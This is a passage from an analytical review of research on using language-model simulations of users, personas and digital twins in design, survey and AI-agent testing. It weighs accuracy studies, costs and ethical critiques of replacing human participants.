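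*Encounters between Artificial and Human Intelligences in Early-Stage Innovation Work* (Notini, Kochoska and Perkel, 2026) describes how the design consultancy IDEO has used conversations with simulated users. One team, working for an American charity that supports older people and their carers, created three simulated carers so that the charity's staff could practise interviewing. The staff also watched IDEO's researchers interview real people. The team found the simulated carers generic and learnt nothing new from them, because their answers mostly repeated the team's own assumptions. This did no harm because the team did not use the answers to develop ideas.

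Another IDEO team, working on rural healthcare in the United States, simulated a patient who spoke limited English. The simulated patient said he struggled with doctors' notes and used Google to translate them at home with his wife. A healthcare practitioner then told the team that US law requires hospitals to provide interpreters for such patients. Notini and colleagues conclude that the simulation could have led the team to solve a problem that didn't exist.

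That conclusion seems too strong. The practitioner was right that the simulated patient left out an important fact about hospitals, but a legal duty to provide interpreters doesn't guarantee that every patient gets one, and an interpreter at the hospital can't help someone reading a doctor's notes at home. The problem might be real, and the team would have to ask patients with limited English to find out.

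Niloufar Salehi had a clearer comparison because she reran a study she had already done with real people. She and her colleagues had interviewed ten underserved families in Oakland, California, about enrolling their children in school, along with four people who had helped such families. The researchers had planned to improve online information, but they concluded from the interviews that families needed personal help from someone they trusted. When Salehi repeated the study in 2023 on a commercial platform for simulated users, the simulated users kept to the prompt and gave feedback on online resources. According to Notini and colleagues, the results did not come close to the original conclusion. This was one trial with a system that is now old, but a team relying on its results would have built a better website for families who needed personal help instead.

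A simulated user can also give the right answer for the wrong reason. One of the three IDEO authors had ChatGPT play their partner, using details such as age, birthplace and interests. It correctly named Zelda as the partner's favourite video game and gave the game's imaginative, open world as the reason. The real partner said that it "literally saved my life when I was a lost teenager". A survey of favourite games would have counted the simulation as correct, but a designer of a new game would have missed the partner's own reason, which was more useful.

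Notini and colleagues also argue that a team needs to do some of the research itself, even if a model could supply perfect findings, because designers who have visited people and discussed what they saw remember it and can use it when a new question comes up months later. There is some support for this in Shin and colleagues (2024), who, as summarised by Amin and colleagues, found that designers understood the user data less well when persona creation was fully automated. Their argument would also help explain why people who create personas find them more useful than people who only receive them. IDEO earns part of its income from research with people, so it has an interest in this conclusion. It still recommends simulated users for practising interviews and for finding unclear questions before the real participants arrive.

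### Two surveys of opinion

IDEO's caution is common among researchers who answer surveys about simulated users. User Interviews' *The State of Synthetic Users* (2026) surveyed 150 researchers in May 2026. Of these, 47 per cent were sceptical of simulated users and wanted more evidence, 24 per cent were cautiously optimistic and 17 per cent were opposed. The most popular use was designing surveys and the questions that screen participants (46 per cent), followed by usability testing (34 per cent) and early exploratory research (32 per cent). About a fifth saw no appropriate use.

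User Interviews sells access to human participants, and it recruited respondents partly through its own newsletter and product, so the survey can't establish what researchers in general think. Only 44 per cent of respondents were at least somewhat familiar with simulated users. The report also doesn't make clear whether the figures for each use describe what researchers have done or what they think would be valuable.

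Accuracy worried 88 per cent of respondents, and 79 per cent feared that colleagues and clients would trust the results too much. About 63 per cent said their teams had no guidance on using simulated users. One senior researcher worried that people could adjust their questions until the simulated users gave the answer they wanted. This would be a new form of the after-the-fact justification that Rönkkö observed. Repeating a study with real participants takes time and money, but a team could put twenty versions of a question to simulated users in an afternoon and present only the most convenient result.

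Amin and colleagues also asked the 17 persona experts they surveyed whether each of 20 possible problems was worse for generated personas, worse for earlier, data-driven ones, or equally bad for both. The most common answer was "worse for generated personas" for 12 problems and "equally bad" for six. The paper reports conflicting counts for the other two.

These are the opinions of only 17 experts, 16 of them academics, whom the researchers recruited through professional connections. The experts compared generated personas only with those made by older statistical techniques, such as grouping similar users, so the results don't show that experts prefer personas written by hand. The technology itself largely explains some of the answers. Fifteen experts thought dependence on outside companies was worse for generated personas, and 14 thought the same of invented facts, which a program that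 only groups data is unlikely to produce.

The experts did not expect generated personas to be better or worse at influencing decisions. Fifteen of the 17 thought both kinds were equally likely to be forgotten, and 14 thought it was equally hard to show an effect for both. Amin and colleagues found little research on whether teams stop using generated personas.

### What real participants can do

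Most of these worries would fade if simulated answers became accurate enough, but in *The Illusion of Artificial Inclusion*, Agnew, Bergman and colleagues (2024) argue that replacing people with AI conflicts with the values of representation, inclusion and understanding, however good the model is. They reviewed 16 proposals to replace human participants with AI (13 papers and reports and three commercial products). Fourteen mentioned speed as a reason, eight cost, eight more diverse data, and six protecting participants from harm. Agnew and colleagues take these aims seriously, and accept that better models may overcome technical faults such as invented facts.

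Representation here means actively finding out what a group needs and responding when its needs change. Inclusion means giving participants some power over the project. Real participants can withhold their data, drop out, object to the whole idea, or report unethical conduct to a regulator or a journalist. When a model replaces them, the developer gains control over what feedback the project receives.

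A simulation can accurately predict people's objections without giving those people any influence. Suppose a city plans an app to monitor people who receive benefits, and a simulation correctly predicts that 70 per cent of them would object. The city then knows about the objection, but no claimant has made it, so nobody is waiting for a reply. At a real meeting, claimants could demand a reply, organise a protest or propose a different app.

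The argument from understanding is weaker. Agnew and colleagues point out that researchers interpret people's answers by imagining themselves in the same position. They describe an alien that appears in a laboratory, nudges the mouse and registers a two on a seven-point scale of preference. The researcher has no reason to think the alien prefers anything, and they think a researcher can't imagine being a language model much more easily. But prediction doesn't require this kind of understanding, as a forecaster's use of a barometer shows. If simulated ratings had reliably matched customers' ratings of many past products, a company could reasonably use them to predict how customers would rate the next one. It would have more trouble using a simulation to learn why customers felt as they did, which is often the purpose of an interview.

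The argument from inclusion is weaker when participants have little power to begin with. A person paid to test a checkout page for an hour has little influence over the shop, so replacing that person with a simulation removes little influence. Agnew and colleagues accept that much participation is this shallow, and want researchers to share more power with participants. Like simulated users, design personas can't object to anything, and companies used them in place of users long before language models could simulate people.

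The obvious objection to Agnew and colleagues is that research with people is expensive. Gilardi and colleagues, whose proposal they reviewed, estimated that a model was about thirty times cheaper than workers on a standard online platform. A start-up that can't afford any interviews doesn't exclude anyone by simulating users. However, companies that can afford interviews are also tempted by the low price, and a manager under pressure to save money may not see why the team needs interviews as well as simulations. The savings also depend on the model's answers being accurate, as many of the proposals acknowledged.

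Another reply is that some people are hard to reach, a description that covers very different groups. The researchers interviewed by User Interviews mentioned senior executives who buy software. Executives who won't give an interview can still influence the product by refusing to buy it, so simulating them does them little harm. Some of the proposals that Agnew and colleagues reviewed would simulate vulnerable or marginalised people, who may have no other way to influence a product. A simulation of blind users, for example, could replace their views with sighted people's ideas of blindness.

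Protecting people from harm is a better reason to simulate them. Aher and colleagues give the example of experiments on what to say to someone who is suicidal, which would be unethical to run on people at risk. Other people may not want to take part in a study. Agnew and colleagues accept this, but think researchers should ask them instead of deciding for them. A team would then have to contact at least some of the people concerned, or an organisation that works with them, before simulating the rest.

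## Building personas from real people's records

A team that has interviewed or surveyed its users can base a persona on what those people said and did. Designers have done this partly to answer critics such as Chapman and Milham, and researchers who simulate users have done it to avoid stereotypes and uniform answers. But someone still has to infer claims about a person from the records, and those inferences can be wrong even when the records are good.

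### Letting software find the groups

Statistical clustering starts from records of behaviour. *Understanding Human–AI Workflows for Generating Personas* (Shin, Hedderich and colleagues, 2024) describes a project in which Zhang and colleagues collected two years of customers' clicks. Software turned each customer's sequence of clicks into a list of numbers, and a clustering algorithm sorted customers with similar numbers into six groups. Each group became the basis of a persona.

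A persona made this way represents a group of real people whom the team can count. If the group contains 1,800 of 10,000 customers, the persona represents 18 per cent of customers, judged only by their clicks. But many clustering algorithms will divide customers into groups even if their behaviour varies smoothly, and clicks don't show what anyone was trying to do. Someone has to supply the persona's goals and attitudes from other evidence or from imagination. Tan and colleagues clustered keywords from more than 200,000 product comments, which do contain people's opinions, but they still had to interpret the groups and write the personas by hand.

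### An argument for every characteristic

Faily and Flechais had carefully analysed the interviews behind one of their earlier personas, but they did not have the analysis to hand when the persona was in use. When people questioned some of its characteristics, the researchers ended up creating a new persona. *Persona Cases* (Faily and Flechais, 2011) proposes supporting each characteristic with an argument, using a layout from the philosopher Stephen Toulmin, and linking each part of the argument to something a participant said.

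The analysts sort quotations from interviews into themes and restate the important ones as short propositions. They then treat each connection between themes as a possible characteristic of the persona and argue for it. Finally, they write the persona's description. If they can't write one that fits the characteristics, they go back to the evidence.

Faily and Flechais used this method to create Rick, who operates a British water-treatment plant. One of his characteristics concerns the computer system that controls the plant:

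| Part of the argument | Rick and the control system |
|---|---|
| Claim | Isolation of the system makes hacking unlikely |
| Grounds (the evidence) | He isn't worried about hackers; systems become infected only if engineers connect infected laptops |
| Warrant (why the evidence supports the claim) | The systems stand alone, with no connection to a network |
| Qualifier (how sure the analysts are) | Probably |
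| Rebuttal (evidence against) | None |

The record proved useful when a specialist objected to a proposed ban on USB devices at plant computers because Rick might bring letters or other documents to work. The team checked his characteristics and the evidence for them, and concluded that he wouldn't typically do this and that the ban wouldn't get in his way. Checking the evidence is a better way to settle such an argument than relying on how people imagine Rick. But his file is based on only six interviews of about an hour each. Operators who bring documents to work might not have mentioned it, and six interviews can't establish how many do.

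The record also lets a reader find mistakes in the argument. The warrant comes from someone who said the systems were "predominantly" separate, then mentioned limited cases in which a screen at one site is used to look after another site eight miles away. This exception belongs in the last row as a rebuttal, but the analysts entered none. With an ordinary persona, nobody outside the original team could have spotted the omission. Rick may still be a fair portrait of what operators believe, but a team that took his belief as a fact about the plant could overlook a security risk.

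All this takes a lot of work. Rick has 32 characteristics, supported by 126 propositions.

### Who should sort the data

Shin and colleagues tested which parts of this work to give a language model. They had an early version of GPT-4 turn survey answers into personas in three ways.

| Who identifies the important characteristics | Who groups the answers | Who writes the personas |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | GPT-4 | GPT-4 |
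| Researchers | GPT-4 | GPT-4 |
| Researchers | Researchers, with clustering software | GPT-4 |

The personas matched the survey data best when the researchers did the grouping and GPT-4 only summarised each group. GPT-4 was not good at picking out the key characteristics by itself. Even when the researchers had chosen the characteristics, it could group people unhelpfully. In a survey about having children, this arrangement produced only personas who didn't want them, for three different reasons, whereas the other two arrangements also produced personas who did.

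GPT-4 was a year old when the study appeared, and a current model might group the answers well without help. But a researcher who groups them personally knows which answers each persona stands for and can look them up when a colleague objects.

### A two-hour interview in the prompt

A simulated user can work directly from a person's own words, without a written persona. For *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,052 American adults. An AI interviewer spoke with each of them for two hours, asking about their life story and their views on current issues and improvising follow-up questions. The transcripts average about 6,500 words. To simulate a participant, the researchers put the whole transcript into the prompt, told the model to imitate that person, and added a new question.

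The participants answered questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of Americans' attitudes and circumstances. They also filled in a personality questionnaire, played economic games for real money and took part in five experiments. About two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview. The original simulations used GPT-4o. In 2026 the researchers reran them with Claude Opus 5.5 and revised the paper. The figures below come from the revision unless stated otherwise.

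### What a score of 0.85 means

People don't always give the same answer twice. Park and colleagues therefore divide the simulation's agreement with a person by that person's agreement with himself or herself two weeks later, and call the result normalised accuracy. If the simulation matches 68 per cent of someone's survey answers and the person repeats 80 per cent of them, the score is:

0.68 ÷ 0.80 = 0.85

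These numbers are close to the original result, which other researchers often quote as 85 per cent, although the simulation got about 69 per cent of the answers right.

The ratio also makes weak simulations look good. In the revised study, people repeated 79.5 per cent of their answers. Guessing the most common answer to each question for everybody matched 59.3 per cent, which gives a score of 0.75 with no information about any individual. It is more informative to ask how far a simulation gets from this guess towards people's own consistency. With interviews, the simulation matched 69.4 per cent:

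(69.4 − 59.3) ÷ (79.5 − 59.3) = 0.50

The interviews therefore took the simulation half of the way. A simulation given only demographic facts matched 60.4 per cent and got about a twentieth of the way, although its normalised accuracy of 0.76 looks respectable.

The score can also exceed 1. Suppose someone says yes to a question on 80 per cent of occasions. Two of this person's answers will agree 68 per cent of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). A simulation that always says yes will agree with the person 80 per cent of the time and score 1.18 (0.80 ÷ 0.68). People who often change their answers can therefore raise a simulation's average score even if it represents them no more accurately.

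### Surveys, personality, games and experiments

Individual records helped much more in some of Park and colleagues' tests than in others. For personality and the games, the table shows the average error, so lower is better.

| | Demographic facts | Interview | Survey answers | Interview and survey | The same people two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey answers matched | 60.4% | 69.4% | 69.3% | 72.8% | 79.5% |
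| Error in personality scores (scale of 1–5) | 0.65 | 0.57 | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.30 |
| Error in economic games (scale of 0–1) | 0.27 | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.21 |
| Size of experimental effects, as a multiple of the real effect | 8.2 | 5.2 | 5.5 | 4.9 | not applicable |

The interview transcripts stated the answer to about one survey question in ten and gave some basis for inferring it for another four in ten. For example, a participant who mentions being a full-time student probably has no supervisor at work. The researchers had removed survey questions that duplicated interview questions, so answering the survey wasn't simply a matter of copying from the transcripts.

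In the 2024 version of the paper, interviews were more effective than survey answers, with normalised accuracy of 0.85 against 0.76. The advantage disappeared in the revision, but the researchers also changed the comparison. In 2024 they withheld a person's answers to all questions in the same category as the one they were predicting. In the revision they withheld only the answers to the survey questions they were asking, so the prompt could include the person's views on closely related subjects.

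For personality, simulations based on demographic facts had the same average error as predicting the sample's average for everyone. The correlation between simulated and real scores was still 0.73, probably because of how it was calculated. According to a later study of digital twins, Park and colleagues calculated correlations across one person's answers, not across people. Most people rate themselves as more agreeable than neurotic, so a simulation that reproduces only this tendency will get much of the pattern right for almost anyone. With both kinds of record, the correlation rose to 0.86 and the error fell about halfway to the level of people's own inconsistency.

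The simulations did not improve on the economic games, such as one in which a player decides how much money to share with someone else. Their errors of 0.27 to 0.29 did not differ significantly, and predicting the sample average for everyone gave an error of 0.28. Whatever information they were given, simulated players came closer than real players to the choice that earns the most money. A two-hour life story may show that someone values generosity, but not how much real money that person will give away.

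In the experiments, the simulations got the order of the effects roughly right but greatly exaggerated their size. A study planned around an effect 4.9 times too large would have about a twenty-fourth of the participants it needed (1 ÷ 4.9²). One of the five experiments had almost no effect on real people. For that experiment, the simulations based on interviews correctly showed no significant effect, but those based on demographic facts showed one, and those based on survey answers showed one in the opposite direction. More information therefore doesn't reliably prevent false findings.

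Three of the researchers later founded Simile, which sells simulations of human behaviour, and a fourth holds shares in it. They designed the study and collected the data before the company was founded, but made the revisions afterwards.

### Five hundred answers instead of an interview

A *digital twin* is a simulated user built from one person's records. In *Twin-2K-500*, Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025) built twins from questionnaires given to 2,058 Americans in four waves, which took each person nearly two and a half hours in total. The 500 questions covered demographics, personality, reasoning ability, attitudes to money, classic experiments on judgement, and whether people would buy certain products. The prompt contains a person's questions and answers as plain text, except for the experiments and purchases, where the twin has to predict the person's answers.

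The twins were 71.7 per cent accurate, and people were 81.7 per cent accurate when they answered the same questions again, a ratio of 0.88. This ratio isn't comparable with Park's 0.85, because Toubia and colleagues gave partial credit for near misses. Random guessing scored 59.2 per cent on their scale, so the twins' score was a little over halfway between guessing and people's own consistency.

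The failures are more revealing than the average. The twins had a person's actual scores on tests of knowledge and reasoning, but often answered like someone who had done better:

- When asked how many African countries are in the United Nations, 98.8 per cent of the twins gave the correct number, 54.
- In a guessing task with one best strategy, every twin chose it, compared with about 30 per cent of people.
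- In a scenario about a vaccine that halved the risk of death but carried a risk of its own, 4 per cent of twins refused it, compared with about 45 per cent of people.

The twins did make the usual human mistake on the problem about Linda the bank teller, but it is so famous that it must have appeared many times in the model's training data.

In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) brought the same people back for 19 new studies, the ones in which extra detail hardly improved accuracy. These studies also tested the default effect, people's tendency to stay with an option already selected for them. The twins showed a strong default effect in a well-known experiment but none in a newly designed one. When a simulation reproduces a textbook finding, the model may therefore be repeating published results.

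The full records helped the twins tell people apart. The correlation between twins' and people's answers to a question averaged 0.20 with full records, compared with 0.15 with only demographic facts and 0.08 with no information about the person. Even 0.20 is a weak correlation, and the twins' average answers were also off by about a third of a standard deviation, roughly the error expected from asking fewer than ten randomly chosen people.

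### Questions far from the record

Individual records raised the match with real survey answers by 9 to 12 percentage points in Park's study, but raised accuracy by only 0.2 points in Peng's. The relevance of the records probably matters most, as it did in the German panel study. A life story has more bearing on a general survey of attitudes than on whether someone would accept a hiring algorithm. Peng's study also gives partial credit for near misses, which makes gains look smaller. A better model can't be the main reason for Park's larger gains, because Park's original simulations with GPT-4o also gained a lot from the interviews, and Peng and colleagues had little success with GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro.

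Peng and colleagues also tested how much information the records contained. For each new question, they trained a conventional statistical model on some participants' real answers and used it to predict the other participants' answers from the same 500 earlier answers. The model needed about 180 people's answers to match the twins' correlation, and even with 650, its correlation stayed below 0.29. If a method trained on hundreds of real answers to the same question can't do better, much of the limit must come from the records, and a more capable language model won't remove that part.

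In *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?*, Jia, Sharma and colleagues (2026) reached a similar result with a Dutch panel that has surveyed the same households for years. They built simulated users from 500 people's background facts and answers before 2023, then tested them on the same people's later answers. In one test, the earlier answers came from one-off surveys on particular topics and the later ones came from the panel's regular questionnaires.

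| What GPT-5.4 knew about the person | Answers matched |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 47.8% |
| 34 background facts | 50.7% |
| Background facts and a summary of earlier answers | 52.1% |
| The same, plus the earlier answers closest in meaning to the question | 53.1% |

Retrieving the relevant answers helped, but adding all the survey history improved results by only 2.4 points over background facts alone. The simulated distributions were closest to the real ones for family, politics and religion, where people's circumstances and views tend to be stable. They were less accurate for leisure, personality and social life, which depend more on experience. Simulated users did best on questions that most people answer the same way, and worst for people with unusual answers. This is a problem for design teams, because they could most easily have guessed the usual answers themselves.

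Tests by the survey firm Verasight found a similar difference. In *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, Morris, Leff and Enns report that one system of twins came within about two percentage points of real polls on approval of Donald Trump and on voting for Congress, but was off by as much as 12.8 points on newer or less prominent questions. Verasight sells surveys of real people, so it has an interest in the result, but the result fits the other studies. Polls already measure presidential approval, so a simulation would be more useful for questions pollsters haven't asked, such as those about a new product.

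### What the records correct

When the records do bear on the question, they reduce several of the errors found in demographic prompts. Park and colleagues measured this on the General Social Survey:

| | Demographic facts | Interview and survey answers | Real people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation, as a multiple of the real one | 0.70 | 0.87 | 1 |
| Average correlation between answers to different questions | 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.12 |
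| Average correlation between attitudes and political ideology | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| Agreement with the person simulated | 61% | 73% | 80% |
| Agreement with a simulation of nobody in particular | 75% | 64% | not measured |

The last two rows show the largest change. With demographic facts, a simulated person's answers were closer to the model's default answers than to the real person's, but with the records they were closer to the real person's. Peng's study found no such reversal with its full twins. Their answers were closer to those of twins with no personal information than to the real people's, and closest to those of twins with demographic facts. So even a very detailed prompt can produce a stereotype if the model finds nothing in it relevant to the question.

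Simulated attitudes still followed ideology about one and a half times as closely as real ones, and they still varied too little. Training an open model, Qwen3.5-27B, on participants' own answers reduced most of these errors further, but it did not make choices in the economic games more realistic. Peng's twins were also still too knowledgeable and rational, even though they were built from detailed records. Peng and colleagues think this error probably comes from the underlying language model and its vast knowledge.

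Records don't necessarily make a simulation fairer to different groups either. The 2024 version of Park's paper reported that interviews reduced accuracy gaps between racial groups. In the revision, the racial gap was 1.8 points larger with interviews alone than with demographic facts. Gaps by education and income shrank when the prompt included both interviews and survey answers. In Peng's study, the twins were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate politics.

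Jia and colleagues grouped the real respondents by their answers, grouped the simulated ones by theirs, and compared the two groupings on a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means no better than chance. Almost every simulation scored close to 0, and the best scored 0.13. A team that clustered simulated users' answers to find its personas would therefore get groups that hardly correspond to real ones, even if each simulated user was built from a real person's records.

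It would also be hard to trace a single answer to its source. In Rick's file, a reader can see which quotation supports which claim and how the analysts got from one to the other. A simulated user's prompt shows what information the model was given, but not whether an answer came from the transcript or from what the model learned in training about people in general. The model can produce an explanation if asked, but that is also generated text and may not reflect where the answer came from.

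### Life stories that belong to nobody

A team without interviews could have a model invent them. Kang (2026), in *User Simulation via Language Models*, argues that many failures of simulated users come from telling an assistant to play a role. Kang prefers models without instruction tuning, because they learnt to continue text by a huge number of different people and no later training has narrowed their range. The method has four steps:

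1. An untuned model receives an open question such as "Tell me about yourself" and writes a life story in the first person.
2. The model continues each story with answers to demographic questions, which gives a probability for each trait of its imaginary author.
3. A program pairs each real survey respondent with the story that fits best.
4. The model continues the chosen story with an answer to the survey question.

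The program measures how well a story fits a respondent by multiplying the probabilities that the story's author has each of the respondent's traits. If the respondent is a woman, in her forties and a Democrat, a story with probabilities of 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5 for these traits scores 0.21. A story with 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1 scores 0.07, because its author is probably not a Democrat. The program can choose the highest-scoring story for each respondent, which may reuse some stories, or it can use each story only once and choose the set of pairs with the highest total score.

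Kang reports that these simulated respondents matched the distribution of answers in Pew Research Center surveys more closely than those built with earlier kinds of persona prompt, including for under-represented groups. When given longer stories in the form of interviews, they also reproduced the exaggerated ideas that American partisans have of each other.

In Li and colleagues' election experiment, generated details pushed the simulated voters to the left, which is a reason for caution. Kang's stories avoid one cause of that drift, since no assistant writes them to fit a given demographic group. But for the longer stories, an instruction-tuned model rejects inconsistent drafts, which could bring back some of the assistant's preferences. The stories also don't count as grounding, because they aren't records of anyone's life. Only the demographic traits come from real people, and such traits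 can predict only so much about an individual.

Individual records may not be necessary for predicting how a group's answers are distributed. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) describes a system that uses no interviews or individual records. On questions held back from surveys of a kind it had trained on, about 4.5 per cent of its simulated answers would have to change to match a group's real distribution. Using the national result for every group would give an error of 5.6 per cent. On new questions, the system's error was 4.7 per cent, compared with 3.3 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5 with only a few examples in the prompt.

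Individual records are expensive to collect. Park and colleagues paid each participant $60 for the interview and the first round of tests, or about $63,000 for the whole sample. They think the expense is worthwhile when researchers will use the simulations for many purposes close to the interview topic, but not when, for example, the interviews cover fashion and the questions are about fitness. Kinzinger and Hartmann suggest building twins from records that companies already hold, such as data from loyalty schemes and repeated customer surveys. A company that only wants to know whether its customers would use voice control would do better to ask a few hundred of them.

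## Testing simulated users against real ones

A survey can show what customers say about voice control, but a company also needs to know whether they would find the button for it and whether the support chatbot could help them when the feature stopped working. To test how well simulated users can answer such questions, researchers have had them use interfaces and AI systems and compared their behavior with real people's.

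### Working through a screen

Touir, Ktata and Soui (2026), in *Grounding Persona-Driven Usability Simulation in Established Standards*, built a system that tries out prototypes of apps and websites in a loop:

1. The program gives the model a picture of the current screen and a list of its buttons, links and fields.
2. The model chooses an action that fits the persona and the task, such as clicking, scrolling or typing.
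3. A browser carries out the action and shows the next screen.
4. The model comments as the persona, and the loop repeats until it finishes the task, gets stuck or runs out of steps.

One persona, Martha R., is poor with technology and relies on clear visual cues. Another, David L., is colour-blind and has to filter products by colour. If Martha clicks the wrong icon, the record shows which icon she clicked and at which step.

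A supervising model then checks whether that icon exists, whether the action fits the persona, and which published usability standard the fault breaks. Twelve experts inspected the same 45 prototypes, three to each. Adding the supervisor raised the share of faults reported under one standard that matched an expert's finding from 75 to 91 per cent, and hardly changed the share of the experts' faults that the system found. The share of cases in which a persona contradicted its own description fell from 45 to 0.8 per cent, but a low figure was almost guaranteed because the supervisor rejects or reruns such steps.

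These numbers show agreement with experts who were applying guidelines, but not that people like Martha would get stuck in the same places. *From Prompts to Users* (Jirásková, 2026), a master's thesis, points out that a model may report a fault because it knows the usability guidelines, without simulating anyone's difficulty. The thesis also cites a system based on GPT-4 that found 73 to 77 per cent of the usability problems in two applications.

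How the model finds faults in a design may not matter much, because the team can check the faults it reports. If it reports an unlabelled icon, the team can look at the icon, and a false alarm wastes a few minutes. Faults that the model misses are a bigger problem, because the report contains no sign of them.

### Sixteen simulated shoppers at Walmart

*AI Personas for UX Research in Large Scale Retail* (Sharma, Phatak and colleagues, 2026) reports a more favourable comparison. The researchers, who all work for Walmart, tested a shopping-app button called "Quick Add with AI" on 16 personas, five for Canada and 11 for Mexico. They compared the answers with those of 150 people in moderated tests, in which a researcher takes participants through a design and asks questions. Both people and personas worried that the button would add the wrong brand, preferred choosing from suggestions to having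 the app add items by itself, and were unsure how Quick Add differed from an ordinary search. Sharma and colleagues report "a high degree of alignment" and suggest that a retailer could cut its spending on outside research by more than 90 per cent.

The researchers compared only themes and gave no measure of agreement. A worry that 5 per cent of people mentioned and one that 60 per cent mentioned would both count as a match. They also designed the personas to resemble the people in the benchmark. In their general procedure, a team compares the simulated answers with any real ones it has, and if they don't match, it rewrites the prompts and tries again. The paper doesn't say whether they rewrote prompts this way for Quick Add. If they did, some of the agreement came from the human answers.

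The personas also sometimes assumed they knew whether Quick Add worked automatically, while real users did not know. This is a serious fault because the test's first question was what people thought the button would do.

Sharma and colleagues argue that a few personas are enough, using a formula that Nielsen and Landauer developed for human participants:

share of faults found = 1 − (1 − L)ⁿ

If one participant finds a share L of the faults, n participants will find 1 − (1 − L)ⁿ of them. With L at 0.32, five people will find about 85 per cent (1 − 0.68⁵). This assumes that each new participant finds the same share of the faults the others missed. But personas played by one model share its errors, so if the model always misses a fifth of the faults, no number of personas will find more than 80 per cent.

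### Clicks and favourite designs

In a first-click test, participants see a picture of a screen and a task, such as activating a membership, and click where they would start. *What Would GPT Click* (Kuric, Demcak and Krajcovic, 2026) reran 12 such tests from real design projects, using GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.2 to simulate the participants. The original tests had 45 tasks and 3,431 human participants. The simulated clicks differed significantly from the human ones in 53 per cent of the tasks. Changing the model, the personas or the temperature made little difference.

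In *Distorted Perspectives of LLM-Simulated Preferences* (2026), the same researchers compared simulated votes with real ones from 29 tests in which people had chosen between designs. The tests covered 78 tasks and 2,073 participants, and the simulated votes differed significantly from the real ones in 44 per cent of tasks. The click tests had about 286 participants each and the preference tests about 71. Small differences are easier to detect in a larger sample, so these results don't show that preferences are easier to simulate than clicks.

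Whether the simulation picks the right winner matters more to a design team. GPT-4.1 picked the real participants' favourite in 53 per cent of tasks. The simulated participants chose between two and three different designs per task on average, so guessing would probably have succeeded about 40 per cent of the time. The simulated votes were also too evenly divided, which could make a clear win look like a near tie.

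These results came from asking the model to answer for a whole audience, in batches of 20. When it simulated one participant at a time, the votes differed significantly from the real ones in 91 per cent of tasks, because nearly all the simulated participants chose the same design. Replacing the detailed personas with blank ones made no significant difference.

GPT's explanations were often worse than its votes. It generated praise for the visibility of buttons that were identical in every design, and described a layout as familiar "from other websites". Some people disliked all the options, but GPT never generated that response.

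GPT-5.2 picked the favourite in 65 per cent of tasks. Kuric and colleagues conclude that this newer model was no better than the older one, since none of its gains were statistically significant. But with 78 tasks, the study could easily have missed a real improvement of 12 points. All three researchers are affiliated with UXtweak, which runs the platform that supplied the tests and has an interest in research with people. They also claim that models can't be relied on to predict more complex behaviour, which goes well beyond their evidence from two OpenAI models looking at still pictures.

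### Playing the customer

Developers also use simulated users to test *AI agents*, programs in which a language model carries out tasks with tools such as a company's order database. Testing an agent that handles refunds requires a customer, and hiring people for every new version is slow and expensive, so developers have a second model play the customer.

*Screen Before You Serve* (2026), for example, prints a prompt from the Brazilian bank Nubank in which GPT-5.6 Sol plays a customer chatting in the bank's app. The prompt contains instructions to write short messages in informal Portuguese with occasional typing errors, followed by a card describing the persona. The customer must end the conversation when the bot solves the problem or passes it to a human, and may send at most ten messages, so the developers partly determined how patient the customer is.

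The best-known test of this kind is τ-bench, which Yao and colleagues published in 2024. It has 115 tasks for an online shop and 50 for an airline. The simulated customer receives instructions, for example to return an air purifier without knowing the order number. The agent receives the company's rules and access to its database, but not the customer's instructions. After the conversation, a program checks whether the database is exactly as it should be and whether the agent gave the customer all the required information. The agent passes a task only if both are true, and its score is the percentage of tasks it passes.

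Nobody checks the simulated customer's work, although the program checks the agent's. *UserProxyBench* (2026) lists ways a simulated customer can spoil a test, such as giving away information, making up facts or stopping early. In one telecoms test, a simulated customer opened with "I'm John Smith, by the way," which meant the agent no longer had to ask for a name, if it was supposed to.

### From the customer's error to the agent's score

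Suppose two agents handle refunds, and both do better when the customer gives an order number at the start. Suppose also that 30 per cent of real customers do this, compared with 80 per cent of simulated ones.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Success when the customer gives the number | 90% | 80% |
| Success when the customer doesn't | 50% | 65% |
| Score with real customers | 62% | 69.5% |
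| Score with simulated customers | 82% | 77% |

Agent A's real score is 0.3 × 90 + 0.7 × 50 = 62, and its simulated score is 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 50 = 82. The simulation overrates A by 20 points and B by only 7.5, so the company would choose the wrong agent. The error is the difference between real and simulated customers' behaviour (50 percentage points) multiplied by the effect of that behaviour on the agent's score (40 points for A and 15 for B). An inaccurate simulation can still rank agents correctly if they all depend equally on the customer's help, but a developer can't assume that they do.

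The score can also be too low, because a simulated customer that leaves out half of the request or gives a wrong address can make a good agent fail.

### People and simulated customers on the same tasks

Two groups of researchers have had people play the customer in τ-bench. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, 451 Americans together covered all 165 tasks three times. The agent, always GPT-5.2, succeeded in 63.6 per cent of conversations with people. It did better with most of the 31 models that played the customer, reaching 77.8 per cent with the most favourable one.

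The conversations suggest why. When asked for a name and postcode, one person typed only "Daiki Johnson 80273". GPT-4o, playing the same customer, answered in full sentences and added that it didn't remember the order number. It finished in three turns, while the person took eight. People wrote three words or fewer in 29 per cent of their turns, compared with 1 per cent for GPT-4o.

The agent did worse with four models specially trained to behave like people than it did with real people. One of these models, UserLM-8B, had imitated ChatGPT users much better than GPT-4o had, but in τ-bench it sometimes introduced itself as the customer service agent. On a 0-to-100 index of overall resemblance to people, it scored 62.0, compared with 71.2 for GPT-4o and 76.0 for the best model, DeepSeek-V3.1. Different groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with each other. Zhou and colleagues think the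 specialised models had trouble following the detailed instructions.

Changing the prompt didn't solve the problem either. Zhou and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, express uncertainty and push back. On 50 tasks, this reduced the share of its messages that were polite from 44 to 28 per cent, closer to people's 11 per cent. But its rate of expressing uncertainty rose from 7 to 13 per cent, further from people's 6 per cent, and its overall index fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

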